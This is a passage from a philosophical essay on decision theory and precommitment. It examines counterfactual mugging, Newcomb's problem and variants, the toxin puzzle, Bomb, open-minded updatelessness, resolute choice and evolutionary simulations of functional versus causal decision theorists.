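A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you are about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability *q* and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is the better policy if (1 − *q*) × $4,950 is more than *q* × $10,000, so *q* must be below about 0.33. But when Omega is already standing in front of you, you have no reason to think that No-mega is around too. You can therefore ignore No-mega if you judge the policy from a standpoint close to the case, though you may not be able to from a much earlier one.

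However, you may never have occupied the standpoint of knowing the game's terms but not how the coin landed. Just before Omega tossed the coin, you had not heard of the game, and when you heard of it you also heard the result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point about such cases generally. You can imagine your earlier self knowing the terms, but then you are consulting a wish you never actually had.

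It can also be unclear where one case ends and the next begins. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, which argues for a modified updateless decision theory, Abram Demski (2024) imagines that Omega returns every week with the same request, based on the same coin toss. On heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week in which you would have paid on tails. Judged from before the toss, paying for a hundred weeks has an expected value of $495,000 (100 × $4,950), so you should pay every time. But just before the second request, you already know that the coin landed tails. If each request counts as a new case, you should pay once and never again. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week, many people who paid happily at first would feel like fools.

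### The day the agent adopted the rule

Suppose you follow causal decision theory until 1 March, when you resolve that from then on you will act as you would have wanted, on that day, to be committed to acting. On 1 June you face Newcomb's problem. Your choice depends on how old Omega's information about you is.

| Omega examined you on | Omega filled the boxes on | You take | You get |
|---|---|---|---|
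| 1 February | 2 February | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| 1 February | 20 May | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| 1 May | 20 May | Only box B | $1,000,000 |

If you make a resolution in March, you can influence only what Omega learns about you afterwards, like the causal agent that rewrites itself before being copied. It is therefore worth resolving to take only box B if Omega examines you in May, and both boxes if it examined you in February, whenever it fills the boxes. This holds even if Omega worked out in February that you would make the resolution and take both boxes as a result, which means that box B is empty.

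The online encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT*, on Arbital, describes such an agent as the program that an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) would write to replace itself if it expected to face Newcomb's problem. The moment of its creation has "magical significance" for the new program, and any further programs it writes keep the original date. Renewing your resolution in April would not change the date either.

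The day of adoption has the advantage of being a real day on which you had definite beliefs. The resolution also works through ordinary causes, so a causal decision theorist can accept it. But nothing about 1 March makes it a better date than any other. Someone who made the same resolution on 31 January would get the million in all three rows.

The date also matters with more ordinary predictors. A friend who confides in you in April may be relying on ten years' acquaintance, nearly all of it from before you adopted the rule. To the extent that her trust rests on those years, adopting the rule could not have produced it, so a commitment dated 1 March gives you no reason to keep her secret. The commitment also depends on what you know at that date. If Omega told you in February that its coin had landed tails, you would be committed to refusing from 1 March.

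### The agent's earliest beliefs

You can avoid an arbitrary date by placing the standpoint at the beginning of your life. Every forecast that anyone makes about you while you are alive then comes after it, and you judge all cases by the same beliefs.

Early beliefs are often bad, which is a problem for judging from an early standpoint. Carlsmith asks whether you would want to be bound by a policy you chose as a child, perhaps one who held a religion you have since rejected. Someone who grew up believing that God punishes gambling might have to refuse Omega for the rest of his life, even after he stopped believing it.

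Going back further, to beliefs formed before any evidence, replaces mistaken beliefs with very broad ones. Demski illustrates the danger with Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward people for having a policy of acting on what they have learned. Suppose your earliest beliefs gave you an even chance of being born there or on Earth, and that on Earth you were sure to meet Omega. By those beliefs, paying Omega is worth half of $4,950, and refusing is worth half of whatever the lizards give. If they give more than $4,950, you should refuse Omega on Earth, however many years you spend there without seeing a lizard.

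An agent cannot start with narrower beliefs, because it needs broad ones to learn what sort of world it is in. Demski argues that updateless decision theory therefore handles puzzles like Nesov's only if we assume that nothing else in the agent's early beliefs interferes. The person stating the puzzle supplies suitable beliefs, but a real agent has to learn that it faces the puzzle.

One remedy is to let the standpoint move. Under Demski's "Eventual Learning" condition, the agent judges policies by beliefs that include everything it had observed up to some past date, and that date keeps advancing. Such an agent can pay Omega when the toss is recent, but it will eventually stop paying for the same coin, and it will also stop worrying about lizards. The objection is that an agent who foresees this will want to stop its standpoint from moving, because by its present beliefs the later changes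 will lose it money.

Demski replied that this objection relies on the early beliefs being trustworthy, and that to his knowledge nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own rule if they could change it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results about when agents would keep their rule, under several versions of the updateless theory. Even a full proof would show only that such an agent endorses its rule given the beliefs it started with, not that those beliefs were any good.

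### An ignorance the agent never had

Most people who decide to pay Omega take what they know now, remove the result of the toss, and ask which policy looks best, rather than actually consulting their past selves. This keeps the terms of the offer and Omega's honesty, and leaves out the lizards and the childhood religion. But it needs a principle for deciding what to remove, because someone who removes too little will refuse to pay, while removing too much brings the lizards back into consideration.

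The calculation also needs a probability for what has been removed. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a follow-up to Nesov's post, discusses where the 0.5 comes from. For a coin, a fairly good answer is that Omega said the coin was fair, so either result had an even chance until the toss.

Carlsmith prefers to have Omega use a digit of pi instead of a coin, because a digit makes it harder to say that you are paying for the sake of other versions of yourself, who live where the result was different. Suppose Omega chooses a digit that neither of you knows and makes its offer before working it out. If the digit is odd, Omega will ask you for $100. If it is even, Omega will give you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been odd. Half of the ten digits are even, so before the digit is calculated, being willing to pay seems to be worth $4,950 on average. Omega then finds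 that the digit is odd and asks you for the $100.

Unlike a coin toss, the digit could not have turned out differently. It follows from the definition of pi by a finite calculation, and standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Any beliefs that obey the theory therefore give "even" a probability of 0, so paying loses $100 for certain, whether or not anyone has done the calculation. A standpoint that gives "even" a probability of 0.5, or anything above the break-even figure of 0.0099, has to leave out some logical consequences of what it includes.

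It is hard to say which consequences of the digit should be removed along with it. Removing the digit alone is not enough, since anyone who still has a formula for pi and can do arithmetic can work it out again. But without arithmetic, you can't calculate what the policies are worth. A limit on calculation, such as an hour with pencil and paper, would exclude a distant digit, but then your answer to Omega may depend on whether you chose an hour or a year. If the bet were on the first digit after the decimal point, which is 1 and therefore odd, hardly anyone would hand over $100, though a person who had never heard of pi would give even odds on its being odd.

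The standpoint must also include beliefs about what Omega would do if the digit were even. With a coin, you can imagine the other result and work forwards, but with the digit you have to imagine that a mathematical truth is false, which brings back the problem that a false assumption implies everything. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, whose work on unforeseen possibilities is discussed below, set these questions aside as unsolved.

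### Values that have changed

So far only the agent's beliefs have changed. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit described a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and asks her to revoke the document.

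Under a general pre-commitment, the nobleman needs no document and no promise from his wife. When he is older, he must decide for himself whether his younger self's wishes bind him. If the standpoint is the day he adopted the rule, and he was a young socialist then, he must give the land away. Meacham's version uses the agent's initial values as well as his initial beliefs, so the answer may instead depend on what he cared about before he became a socialist.

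This demand is much stronger than the one on the hitchhiker, who wants to live and to keep his money both in the desert and in town. His earlier self chose to be someone who would pay for the sake of ends he still has, and he is alive because of that choice. The older nobleman gets nothing he wants from his younger self's willingness to give the land away.

A rule that lets the young man bind his older self gives priority to whichever values came first, and people do not in general start with their best ones. The young man's ideals seem nobler, which makes it easy to side with him. But if he had been a reactionary at twenty, had bound himself never to part with an acre, and had become a socialist at fifty, the same rule would keep the land from the peasants.

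One could instead combine earlier beliefs with present values. The traveller would still pay, and so would the person who meets Omega, because their values have not changed. The older nobleman would keep his land unless the promise had served his present values. If the peasants had improved the estate for twenty years because they foresaw that he would give it to them, he might wish, looking back, that he had been committed to giving them something, even if he now cared only for money. The young man, however, cannot rely on this combination. He can see that his later values will govern, so he still needs the document and his wife.

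### Possibilities the agent never thought of

An agent's earlier beliefs may also have left something out. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, give an example based on the game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. The other driver moves first, but he predicts Alice's policy perfectly and chooses his best reply to it. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare. He will dare if she would swerve on seeing him dare, but swerve if she would dare regardless, so she commits to daring and expects to get 0.

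Then he dares anyway. It occurs to Alice for the first time that some drivers are crazy and dare regardless of the other person's policy. If she had thought of this earlier and given it probability *c*, always daring would have been worth −10*c* and swerving when he dares would have been worth −1, so swerving would have been the better policy if *c* were above 0.1.

Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-minded if it ignores the new possibility and sticks to its plan, which here leads to a crash. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given the possibility at the start, if it had thought of it then, and follows the policy that is best under those revised beliefs. If Alice decides that *c* should have been 0.2, then daring was worth −2 and she swerves.

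Revising the standpoint differs from ordinary updating. A sane driver who had predicted that Alice would dare regardless would have swerved. An Alice who updated on seeing that the other driver had not swerved would therefore conclude that this one is crazy, and she would swerve whatever *c* was. The open-minded Alice who decides that *c* should have been 0.05 keeps going, because by her revised beliefs the policy of daring was worth −0.5 and was better than swerving, even though in this case it probably means a collision.

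Open-mindedness also lets other people exploit Alice. If a sane driver knows that his daring will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, he will dare, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got if she were closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that no version of the rule can in general be both best by the revised beliefs and immune to such exploitation. They define a version in which Alice keeps her policy whenever revising it would expose her to exploitation. At *c* = 0.2, this version has her keep daring, even though her expected payoff is −2 by her own revised beliefs. They prefer the version that is sometimes exploited, which seems right if crazy drivers are at all common.

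The proposal depends on the probability that Alice "should have" assigned, and Macé and colleagues leave open how to find it. Giving each type of driver an equal chance would make *c* 0.5. Another popular principle keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities the same, but it doesn't determine the new one's probability, and critics have argued that a new possibility can itself be a reason to change the old ratios. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesian theory can deal with newly conceived possibilities without amendment. Even if this is right, Alice still needs a probability for crazy drivers.

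In a reply to a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness*, one of the proposal's defenders described the choice as between the perspective of Alice's less-aware self and the beliefs she should have had. The less-aware self actually existed, whereas the other standpoint is another idealised state of ignorance, because Alice never knew about crazy drivers without having seen this one dare.

Macé and colleagues also ask whether agents should be open-minded about their values, but do not answer the question. They suggest that an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded if it feared coming to hold beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse. The young nobleman feared such a change in himself.

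### Whether any standpoint is privileged

Carlsmith is sympathetic to paying in cases like the hitchhiker's, and does not think the certain loss of money is a decisive objection. His main doubt is about what the rule implies. He asks how far one should rewind one's beliefs, and why to that point. He also asks whether, if one rewinds to before birth, the soul about to be born knows any logic. A vastly more intelligent version of one's childhood self would judge better than the child, but someone would still have to specify what it must forget and what it should learn for the first time.

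He argues that even with an agreed standpoint, it may be impossible to work out which policy is best from there. The traveller should pay if we judge from his time in the desert, but if we judge from early enough in his life, a policy of never getting into the car might be better, because it would discourage his younger self from taking foolish trips into the desert. Nobody takes that suggestion seriously, but it is hard to rule out without saying which standpoint is right.

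Soares replied that the hitchhiker need not imagine himself back in the desert with his old beliefs. If the driver predicted correctly, then "I am in town and I refuse to pay" is impossible. When the hitchhiker imagines refusing, he should therefore imagine dying in the desert, because that is what happens to people who refuse. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* reaches the same result by letting the driver's prediction change along with the hitchhiker's imagined choice.

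If this is right, the hitchhiker's case doesn't require a choice of standpoint, but counterfactual mugging still does. Omega asks for the $100 on tails whatever it has predicted, so refusing is consistent with everything you have seen. Paying makes sense only if you still give weight to heads, even though you know the coin didn't land that way.

Demski answers that one has to learn which standpoint is correct, as one learns other things. He points out that a coin is never really fair, because it lands one way or the other, and the even odds describe somebody's uncertainty. If accuracy were all that mattered, the best belief about Omega's coin would be that it landed tails, and nobody would pay. Judging from even odds therefore requires some further standard for beliefs, and he thinks people are still working out what theirs is. He sketches one possibility, in which possible worlds bargain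 with one another over the policy. A branch such as Lizard World, which makes demands on all the others, might then count for little. He calls the sketch hand-wavy and notes that it is hard to apply to counterfactual mugging itself, because the heads side has nothing to offer the tails side in return.

In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an originator of open-minded updatelessness replied that their proposal already allowed for this kind of learning. An agent could revise its standpoint after thinking of new possibilities or reflecting on how beliefs ought to be set in the first place. This reflection might even lead to an "objective" starting point, which would settle what "would have wished" means, but philosophers have long disagreed about whether one exists.

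## Testing whether the rule pays and whether following it is rational

A person can believe that they would benefit from being someone who keeps secrets and still doubt that it is rational to keep a particular one. Whether the rule benefits its followers depends on how they do across all the situations they meet, but the rationality of following it concerns a single act, when the person may already have had the benefit. Parfit's traveller thinks that he would gain by being trustworthy but that handing over the money would be irrational.

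### Newcomb's Revenge

One-boxers, who take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, usually end up far richer than two-boxers, who take both. Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that, unless the two groups do equally well everywhere else, this doesn't show that it pays to be a one-boxer.

His counterexample, Newcomb's Revenge, also has a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box. This time a demon has tried to find out what you would do in Newcomb's original problem. If she concluded that you would take both boxes there, she put a million in the opaque box, and otherwise she left it empty. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since the demon doesn't care what you do in it. If no predictor ever makes a mistake, the results are these:

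| | Original problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer in the original | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxer in the original | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Let *s* be the share of original problems among the problems of these two kinds that you meet. A one-boxer gets *s* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *s*) × 1,000 on average, and a two-boxer gets *s* × 1,000 + (1 − *s*) × 1,001,000. The one-boxer gets more on average only if *s* is more than 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.025%.

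The threshold changes if one kind of predictor is more accurate than the other. If predictors in the original problem are right only 60% of the time, a one-boxer averages $600,000 and a two-boxer $401,000, a difference of $199,000. Against a Revenge demon who is always right, the one-boxer still ends up $1,000,000 behind the two-boxer. The original problem would then have to make up more than 83% of the cases for one-boxing to earn more on average.

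But general pre-commitment doesn't require anyone to be a one-boxer. Someone who expected to meet mostly Revenge demons would want to be committed to taking both boxes in the original problem, and so would take both under the rule. Newcomb's Revenge is therefore an objection to a fixed habit of one-boxing, and to any theory that considers only the problem in front of the agent. Someone who chooses one policy to cover both problems is at risk only if they are wrong about which predictors are common.

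In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who sets agents' options according to the decision theory they follow. Followers of functional decision theory must choose between bad options and worse ones, while followers of causal decision theory get great options. An engineer building an agent for this environment would be wise to choose causal decision theory.

Any other policy can face equally hostile surroundings, so no policy does best in every possible world. For any policy *f*, we can imagine a demon who reads policies perfectly and pays a million to everyone except those who follow *f*. In that world, *f* does worse than every alternative. Switching to another policy *g* would earn the million there, but not in a world where the demon pays everyone except followers of *g*.

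### Whether fair tests exclude the demons

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a condition that would exclude such demons. According to Schwarz, who refereed a draft of their paper for a philosophy journal, they counted a dilemma as fair if its outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that dilemma. They claimed that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in every fair dilemma where the agent's beliefs are accurate.

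The condition is meant to ensure that a test rewards people for what they choose, regardless of how they reach the choice. Defenders of causal decision theory have often said that Newcomb's problem fails this test, because the predictor rewards people whom she expects to be irrational. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, answers that predictors in these problems don't care about anyone's reasoning. Suppose a causal decision theorist expects to feel terrible if he cheats his rescuer. It is then rational for him to pay, so the driver will pick him up. If she instead foresees that he will irrationally keep the money, she will leave him behind.

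But the demon in Newcomb's Revenge doesn't care about reasoning either. She rewards anyone who would take both boxes in the original problem. She fails the condition only because she rewards a choice in a different dilemma, and that alone probably doesn't make her unfair. People often treat one another this way. An employer may refuse to hire someone who would cheat at cards, and a gang may trust only recruits who would break their word to outsiders.

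Schwarz also finds the phrase "depends on" ambiguous. A causal decision theorist will say that the original problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. If "depends on" refers to what the choice is evidence for, evidential decision theory will often do better than the functional theory. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which functional agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to their theory.

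A reader of his post defended the condition in January 2019, arguing that a decision theory isn't at fault for failing to protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it. No theory can do that, because a theory can affect only which option an agent picks, not which theory the agent started with. This seems right for ranking theories, but someone deciding whether to adopt general pre-commitment needs to know how it would work out among the people they will actually meet, including the unfair ones.

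Another reader argued in 2023 that Revenge demons are rare, while people decide all the time whether to trust someone with power over them, based on how they judge that person's character. If so, *s* is well above one half and trustworthy people do better. Schwarz answered that the argument may oversimplify what people want. Problems like Newcomb's might be common if people cared only about money or years in prison, but they also care about the other person, their own integrity and doing the right thing.

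He had already suggested in 2018 that the best agent for a world like ours would follow causal decision theory and care what happens to others. One of his examples is a man so proud that he would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than pay. People would rarely try to blackmail him, and he needs no special decision rule to refuse, because refusing is what he most wants to do. On this view, trustworthiness still benefits the agent, but it consists in what the agent cares about rather than in a special decision rule. The agent has to care enough about others, however. A traveller who cares about his driver, but less than he cares about $1,000, will still keep the money.

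Schwarz also disputes how to measure success. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Among people already being blackmailed, those who pay do far better. But among everyone a blackmailer might have approached, those who would refuse do better, because fewer of them get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it more adequate to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however they arose, but he admits he can't prove this. If we are asking whether it pays to be a certain kind of agent, the comparison that includes people who were never blackmailed seems right, because the kind of agent you are affects which problems you face.

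Even the wider comparison doesn't always favour functional decision theory. In Schwarz's Procreation case, you know that having children would make you miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following it meant remaining childless, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. Following it therefore means having children, so its followers live worse lives than causal decision theorists, who remain childless. A reader objected that each earlier father in the line would have needed the same reason, so the line could never have begun. Schwarz replied that he had meant the connection between father and child to be only probable.

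### An evolutionary test

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, made the theories compete in a simulated population. In each generation, the agents played a game 100 times. The program then copied 1% of them, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with lower earners more likely to be removed. It also assigned a new type at random to 0.1% of the agents.

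The first game was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got 1. The population of 10,000 contained equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and functional agents. The defectors stood for causal decision theorists, who always defect in a single game of this kind. Before each game, every player received a signal of the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The functional agents cooperated only if the signal indicated another functional agent.

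| Type | Average payoff in the first generation |
|---|---|
| Functional agent | 6.8 |
| Defector | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 3.1 |

Functional agents came to dominate the population. When Topper made the signal less accurate, their advantage disappeared at 60% accuracy, because they no longer expected to gain by cooperating and defected like everyone else. At about 65%, they began to cooperate and eventually took over. They also did well in six runs with randomly chosen payoffs.

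When defectors started with a majority of about nine to one, functional agents still took over, but more slowly. Topper concludes that functional agents can invade a population of defectors. However, they started cooperating only once the two groups were about equal in size, and until then they behaved and earned like defectors. The simulation also reassigns types at random, which pushes the population towards equal numbers regardless of earnings. When Topper turned this off, the ratio stayed at around nine to one. The simulation therefore shows that the disposition spreads once it is common, but gives little evidence that its earnings can make it common in the first place.

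In the second game, 3,000 agents faced a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, rewards of 10,000 and 1,000, and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. A functional agent earns 9,910 on average (0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000), and a causal one earns 1,100 (0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000). Functional agents took over quickly, even when there were none at the start. Topper then chose the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, and functional agents quickly came to dominate in three of six runs. The lowest accuracy in those three was 68.9%.

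In the third game, each player tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78% functional and 22% causal agents. This is weaker evidence because Topper programmed the causal agents to ignore one another when estimating the average. Topper describes their behaviour as perhaps rather shallow.

None of the games included anything like a Revenge demon, and the agents cared only about their payoffs. The functional agents also knew how common each type was and how reliable the signal was. Under these conditions, the disposition benefits agents if others can detect it moderately well. Topper hoped this would help settle what is rational. But Schwarz already grants that purely selfish functional agents often do better on average than purely selfish causal ones, and denies that this makes their choices right.

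### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device will read your intention at midnight, and if you qualify, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. You may not use tricks such as hypnosis or a bet that you would lose by not drinking.

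By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and it seems you can't intend to do something you expect not to do. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention at will, however good their reasons for having it, because what they can intend depends on their reasons for the act.

If a day's illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000, being someone who would drink is worth $990,000, compared with nothing for being someone who would not. A person who sincerely intended to drink and then changed his mind would keep the whole million, but nobody can plan to do this, because planning to change your mind means you don't intend to drink. Under general pre-commitment, you should therefore drink. This is harder to accept than paying the driver, because she wanted her fare, whereas nobody benefits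 if you drink the toxin and the billionaire doesn't ask you to.

Kavka's argument assumes that a plan can be rational only if there will be good enough reasons to carry it out. Verbeek rejects this assumption in *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007). In his main example, Ulysses is walking home to his wife and expects to pass a bar where his friends are drinking. He prefers to go home, but knows that when they call to him he will prefer to join them. Verbeek argues that it is rational for Ulysses to decide in advance, because he has reason to distrust the judgement he will make outside the bar. A plan is also useless if people reconsider it without new information, so Ulysses should keep walking when his friends call.

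Only part of this applies to the toxin puzzle. You learn nothing unexpected between midnight and the afternoon, so you have no new reason to reconsider. But you will understand the situation just as well in the afternoon, so you also have no reason to distrust your later judgement. Verbeek himself describes an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls disgusting and expects to change his mind in a few years. The boy should not commit himself to avoiding girls, because he can expect his later judgement to be sound.

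Justifying drinking would require the stronger claim that deciding to do something can itself create a reason to do it. Critics call this bootstrapping, because it would let people create reasons for themselves from nothing. The philosopher John Broome proposed the weaker view that a decision creates no reason but requires you to either carry it out or give it up. Someone who had intended to drink could meet this requirement by giving up the decision after midnight.

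Verbeek replies with the case of a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter if it lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. It lands tails, so fairness requires her to give it to Jane, though it would have required her to give it to Peter if she had assigned heads to Jane. He concludes that her decision created a reason. But her decision matters because she owes fairness to both children, and no one has any such claim on you to drink the toxin. The driver arguably has such a claim on the traveller, so bootstrapping is easier to accept in the traveller's case.

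### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case called Bomb in which functional decision theory tells you to give up your life. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb, which will kill you if you take that box. A predictor, long since dead, put the bomb there if she predicted that you would take the right-hand box, and left the box empty if she predicted that you would take the left. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion.

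Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, rewrites the case so that the prediction is clearly about what you would do on seeing the bomb. Let *D* be how bad your death would be, in dollars. The two policies then compare as follows:

| Policy on seeing the bomb | Chance that there is a bomb | Expected cost in advance | Cost after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left-hand box | 10⁻²⁴ | *D* × 10⁻²⁴ | *D* |
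| Take the right-hand box | Almost 1 | Almost $100 | $100 |

If you choose a policy in advance, taking the left-hand box is better unless *D*, the dollar value you place on your life, is more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion). If you value your life at $10 million, the expected cost of that policy is 10⁻¹⁷ dollars. Anyone who would drive across town to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of death for the same gain.

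A defender of taking the left-hand box can point out that, for every person with that policy who dies, about 10²⁴ others save $100. A critic can reply that you are alone in the universe and can see the bomb. As in counterfactual mugging, the defence must assume that you should still give weight to possibilities you know did not occur. Schwarz rejects a similar assumption about blackmail, saying that once you are blackmailed, you can no longer choose not to be.

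Nobody should be as certain as the case requires. A real person who saw the bomb would suspect that someone had lied about the predictor, and that possibility also affects which policy is better. Let *e* be the chance that there will be a bomb in the left-hand box even though you are someone who would take it. The policy of taking that box then has an expected cost of *D* × *e*, which for a life worth $10 million is more than $100 once *e* is above 1 in 100,000. Few people could be that sure of what they had heard about a dead stranger, so in any version they might really face, following the rule would mean paying the $100. Schmied also says that in real life you should rethink your assumptions. Bomb is a problem for general pre-commitment only if we stipulate that you are certain of the set-up.

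### Binding and Meacham's objection

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne accepted that rational people sometimes do badly, and argued that this happens because they cannot bind themselves. Binding means making a later act certain, so that no decision remains when the time comes.

Meacham retells one of their cases, which involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one at a time, speeding up so that he offers every piece within two minutes. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, which is as bad for her as losing 10. No single piece makes the difference between taking finitely and infinitely many, so she gains by taking each one, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 −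 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start to take only the first 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the case shows how useful it is to be able to bind oneself and is no objection to standard decision theory. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different decision from the one in the story. He compares her to a man who must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has almost certainly predicted his choice and is waiting there. If the man could toss a coin whose result Death couldn't predict, he would have an even chance of surviving. But that doesn't help him if he has no coin, or excuse a theory that gives him bad advice.

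Meacham accepts that we can't blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding, but he says his own rule avoids this one without binding. Under his rule, Eve follows the strategy that was best by her initial beliefs and values, so she stops after finitely many pieces without being forced to. He adds that binding doesn't help causal decision theorists against a predictor who filled the boxes before they were born.

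Greene makes a similar objection with a joke about charm. A sufficiently charming traveller could talk the driver into giving him a lift whatever she predicted. The reasoning of Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne would then let us say that the driver leaves ordinary travellers behind because they lack charm.

These objections are strong if a theory of rational choice has to give good advice to people as they are. But Meacham's rule has trouble doing this too, because it compares strategies as if people would stick to them. He admits that under this rule, an alcoholic should go to a bar to enjoy the company without drinking, even if she expects to give in and drink. Someone like her may still need to bind herself.

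Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents could bind themselves, but he insists that a bound agent makes no choice when the time comes and simply carries out the plan. On his view, nobody can rationally decide to take only one box, though a rational person might end up taking only one. Wolfgang Spohn proposed in 2011 that causal decision theorists should bind themselves to one-boxing even before they know they will face Newcomb's problem. General pre-commitment would extend this to every decision, but whether such a broad commitment is beneficial depends on which demons the agent expects to meet.

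### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen held that people can carry out a plan without binding themselves to it. In what he called resolute choice, a person chooses to follow an earlier plan because she adopted it. A resolute traveller gets to town, sees that he could keep the money, and still pays. McClennen (1990), quoted by Greene, described his book as a brief for "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

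David Gauthier proposed a general rule about plans, which Greene states as follows: if following a plan maximised your expected utility at some earlier time, you should now act as the plan requires. Under this rule, you should drink the toxin, because the plan to drink was best before midnight. But Gauthier did not specify the earlier time, and under the rule the traveller should pay only if that time is before the driver judged him. Greene's solution, which he calls inceptive maximization, is to judge plans from the beginning, but this raises the difficulties about early standpoints again.

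The main objection to all such views is that people don't control their later choices in the way planning assumes. Schwarz makes it in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, while discussing Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance example. You first take either an opaque box alone or both that box and an empty transparent one. The opaque box holds $100 if an almost infallible predictor expected you to take only that box. You then bet on whether she predicted your choice correctly. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

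| Plan | If she predicted one box | If she predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When you bet, you should bet that the predictor was right, since she nearly always is. But for each plan that includes this bet, another plan pays more whatever she predicted. Taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong pays $50 more than taking one and betting that she was right. Taking one and betting that she was wrong pays $50 more than taking both and betting that she was right. A causal decision theorist who could choose a whole plan would therefore avoid betting that she was right, even though he will make that bet if he makes the choices one at a time.

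Schwarz doesn't think this discredits the causal theory, because choosing a whole plan would require you to control both choices at once. When you choose a box, you control only that choice, and you should treat your later bet like another person's act. Someone who believes in resolute choice will reply that people control their later acts by adopting plans. The two sides therefore start from different views of how a person is related to her later self. The example also doesn't show that planning leads to bad results in general. If the prediction varies with the plan, as it does in the policy formula, the best plan is to take one box and bet that the predictor was right, which nearly always pays $125.

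Greene bases his position on the claim that rational decisions are those that reliably produce what we value, given what we believe. If this is correct, a theory that regularly leaves well-informed people worse off than they need to be must be mistaken. Schwarz instead holds that you should make the most of your present situation, and on that view it is no surprise that rational people sometimes do worse than others.

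### Rational irrationality and separate commitment

Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself irrational. In one example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him act irrationally for a while, so that the robber can get nothing by threatening him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational, even though it helps protect his family. In the same way, it may be rational for the traveller to make himself trustworthy, although paying the driver would still be irrational if he cares only about his own interests. Parfit's view depends on judging an act separately from the disposition that produces it, which Gauthier refuses to do.

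Schmied proposes a similar separation, in which decision theory covers which choices are rational and a separate subject, "commitment theory", covers how we ought to make our future selves act irrationally. He asks readers to make a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to. He claims that they will then act as functional decision theory recommends, without having to believe that they can change the past or that it is rational to take the box with the bomb. A commenter, apparently the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, agreed that there are two questions and said that the most rational decision procedure does not always produce the most rational act. He compared this to the conflict between judging each act by its consequences and judging it by the rule whose consequences are best.

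Schmied regards it as a tautology that the great commitment is beneficial, but this is true only if we already know which commitments would have been good, which depends on the standpoint and on the predictors one is likely to meet. It also matters when the commitment is made. Another commenter thought that it would change only how people respond to things they learn afterwards. Schmied anticipates this objection in a footnote, saying that practically nobody has predicted our earlier selves in enough detail for it to be a problem. But in his own version of Bomb, the predictor has long been dead. If she died before you made the commitment, then by causal reasoning making it could not affect what she put in the box, so you had no reason to let it cover that case.

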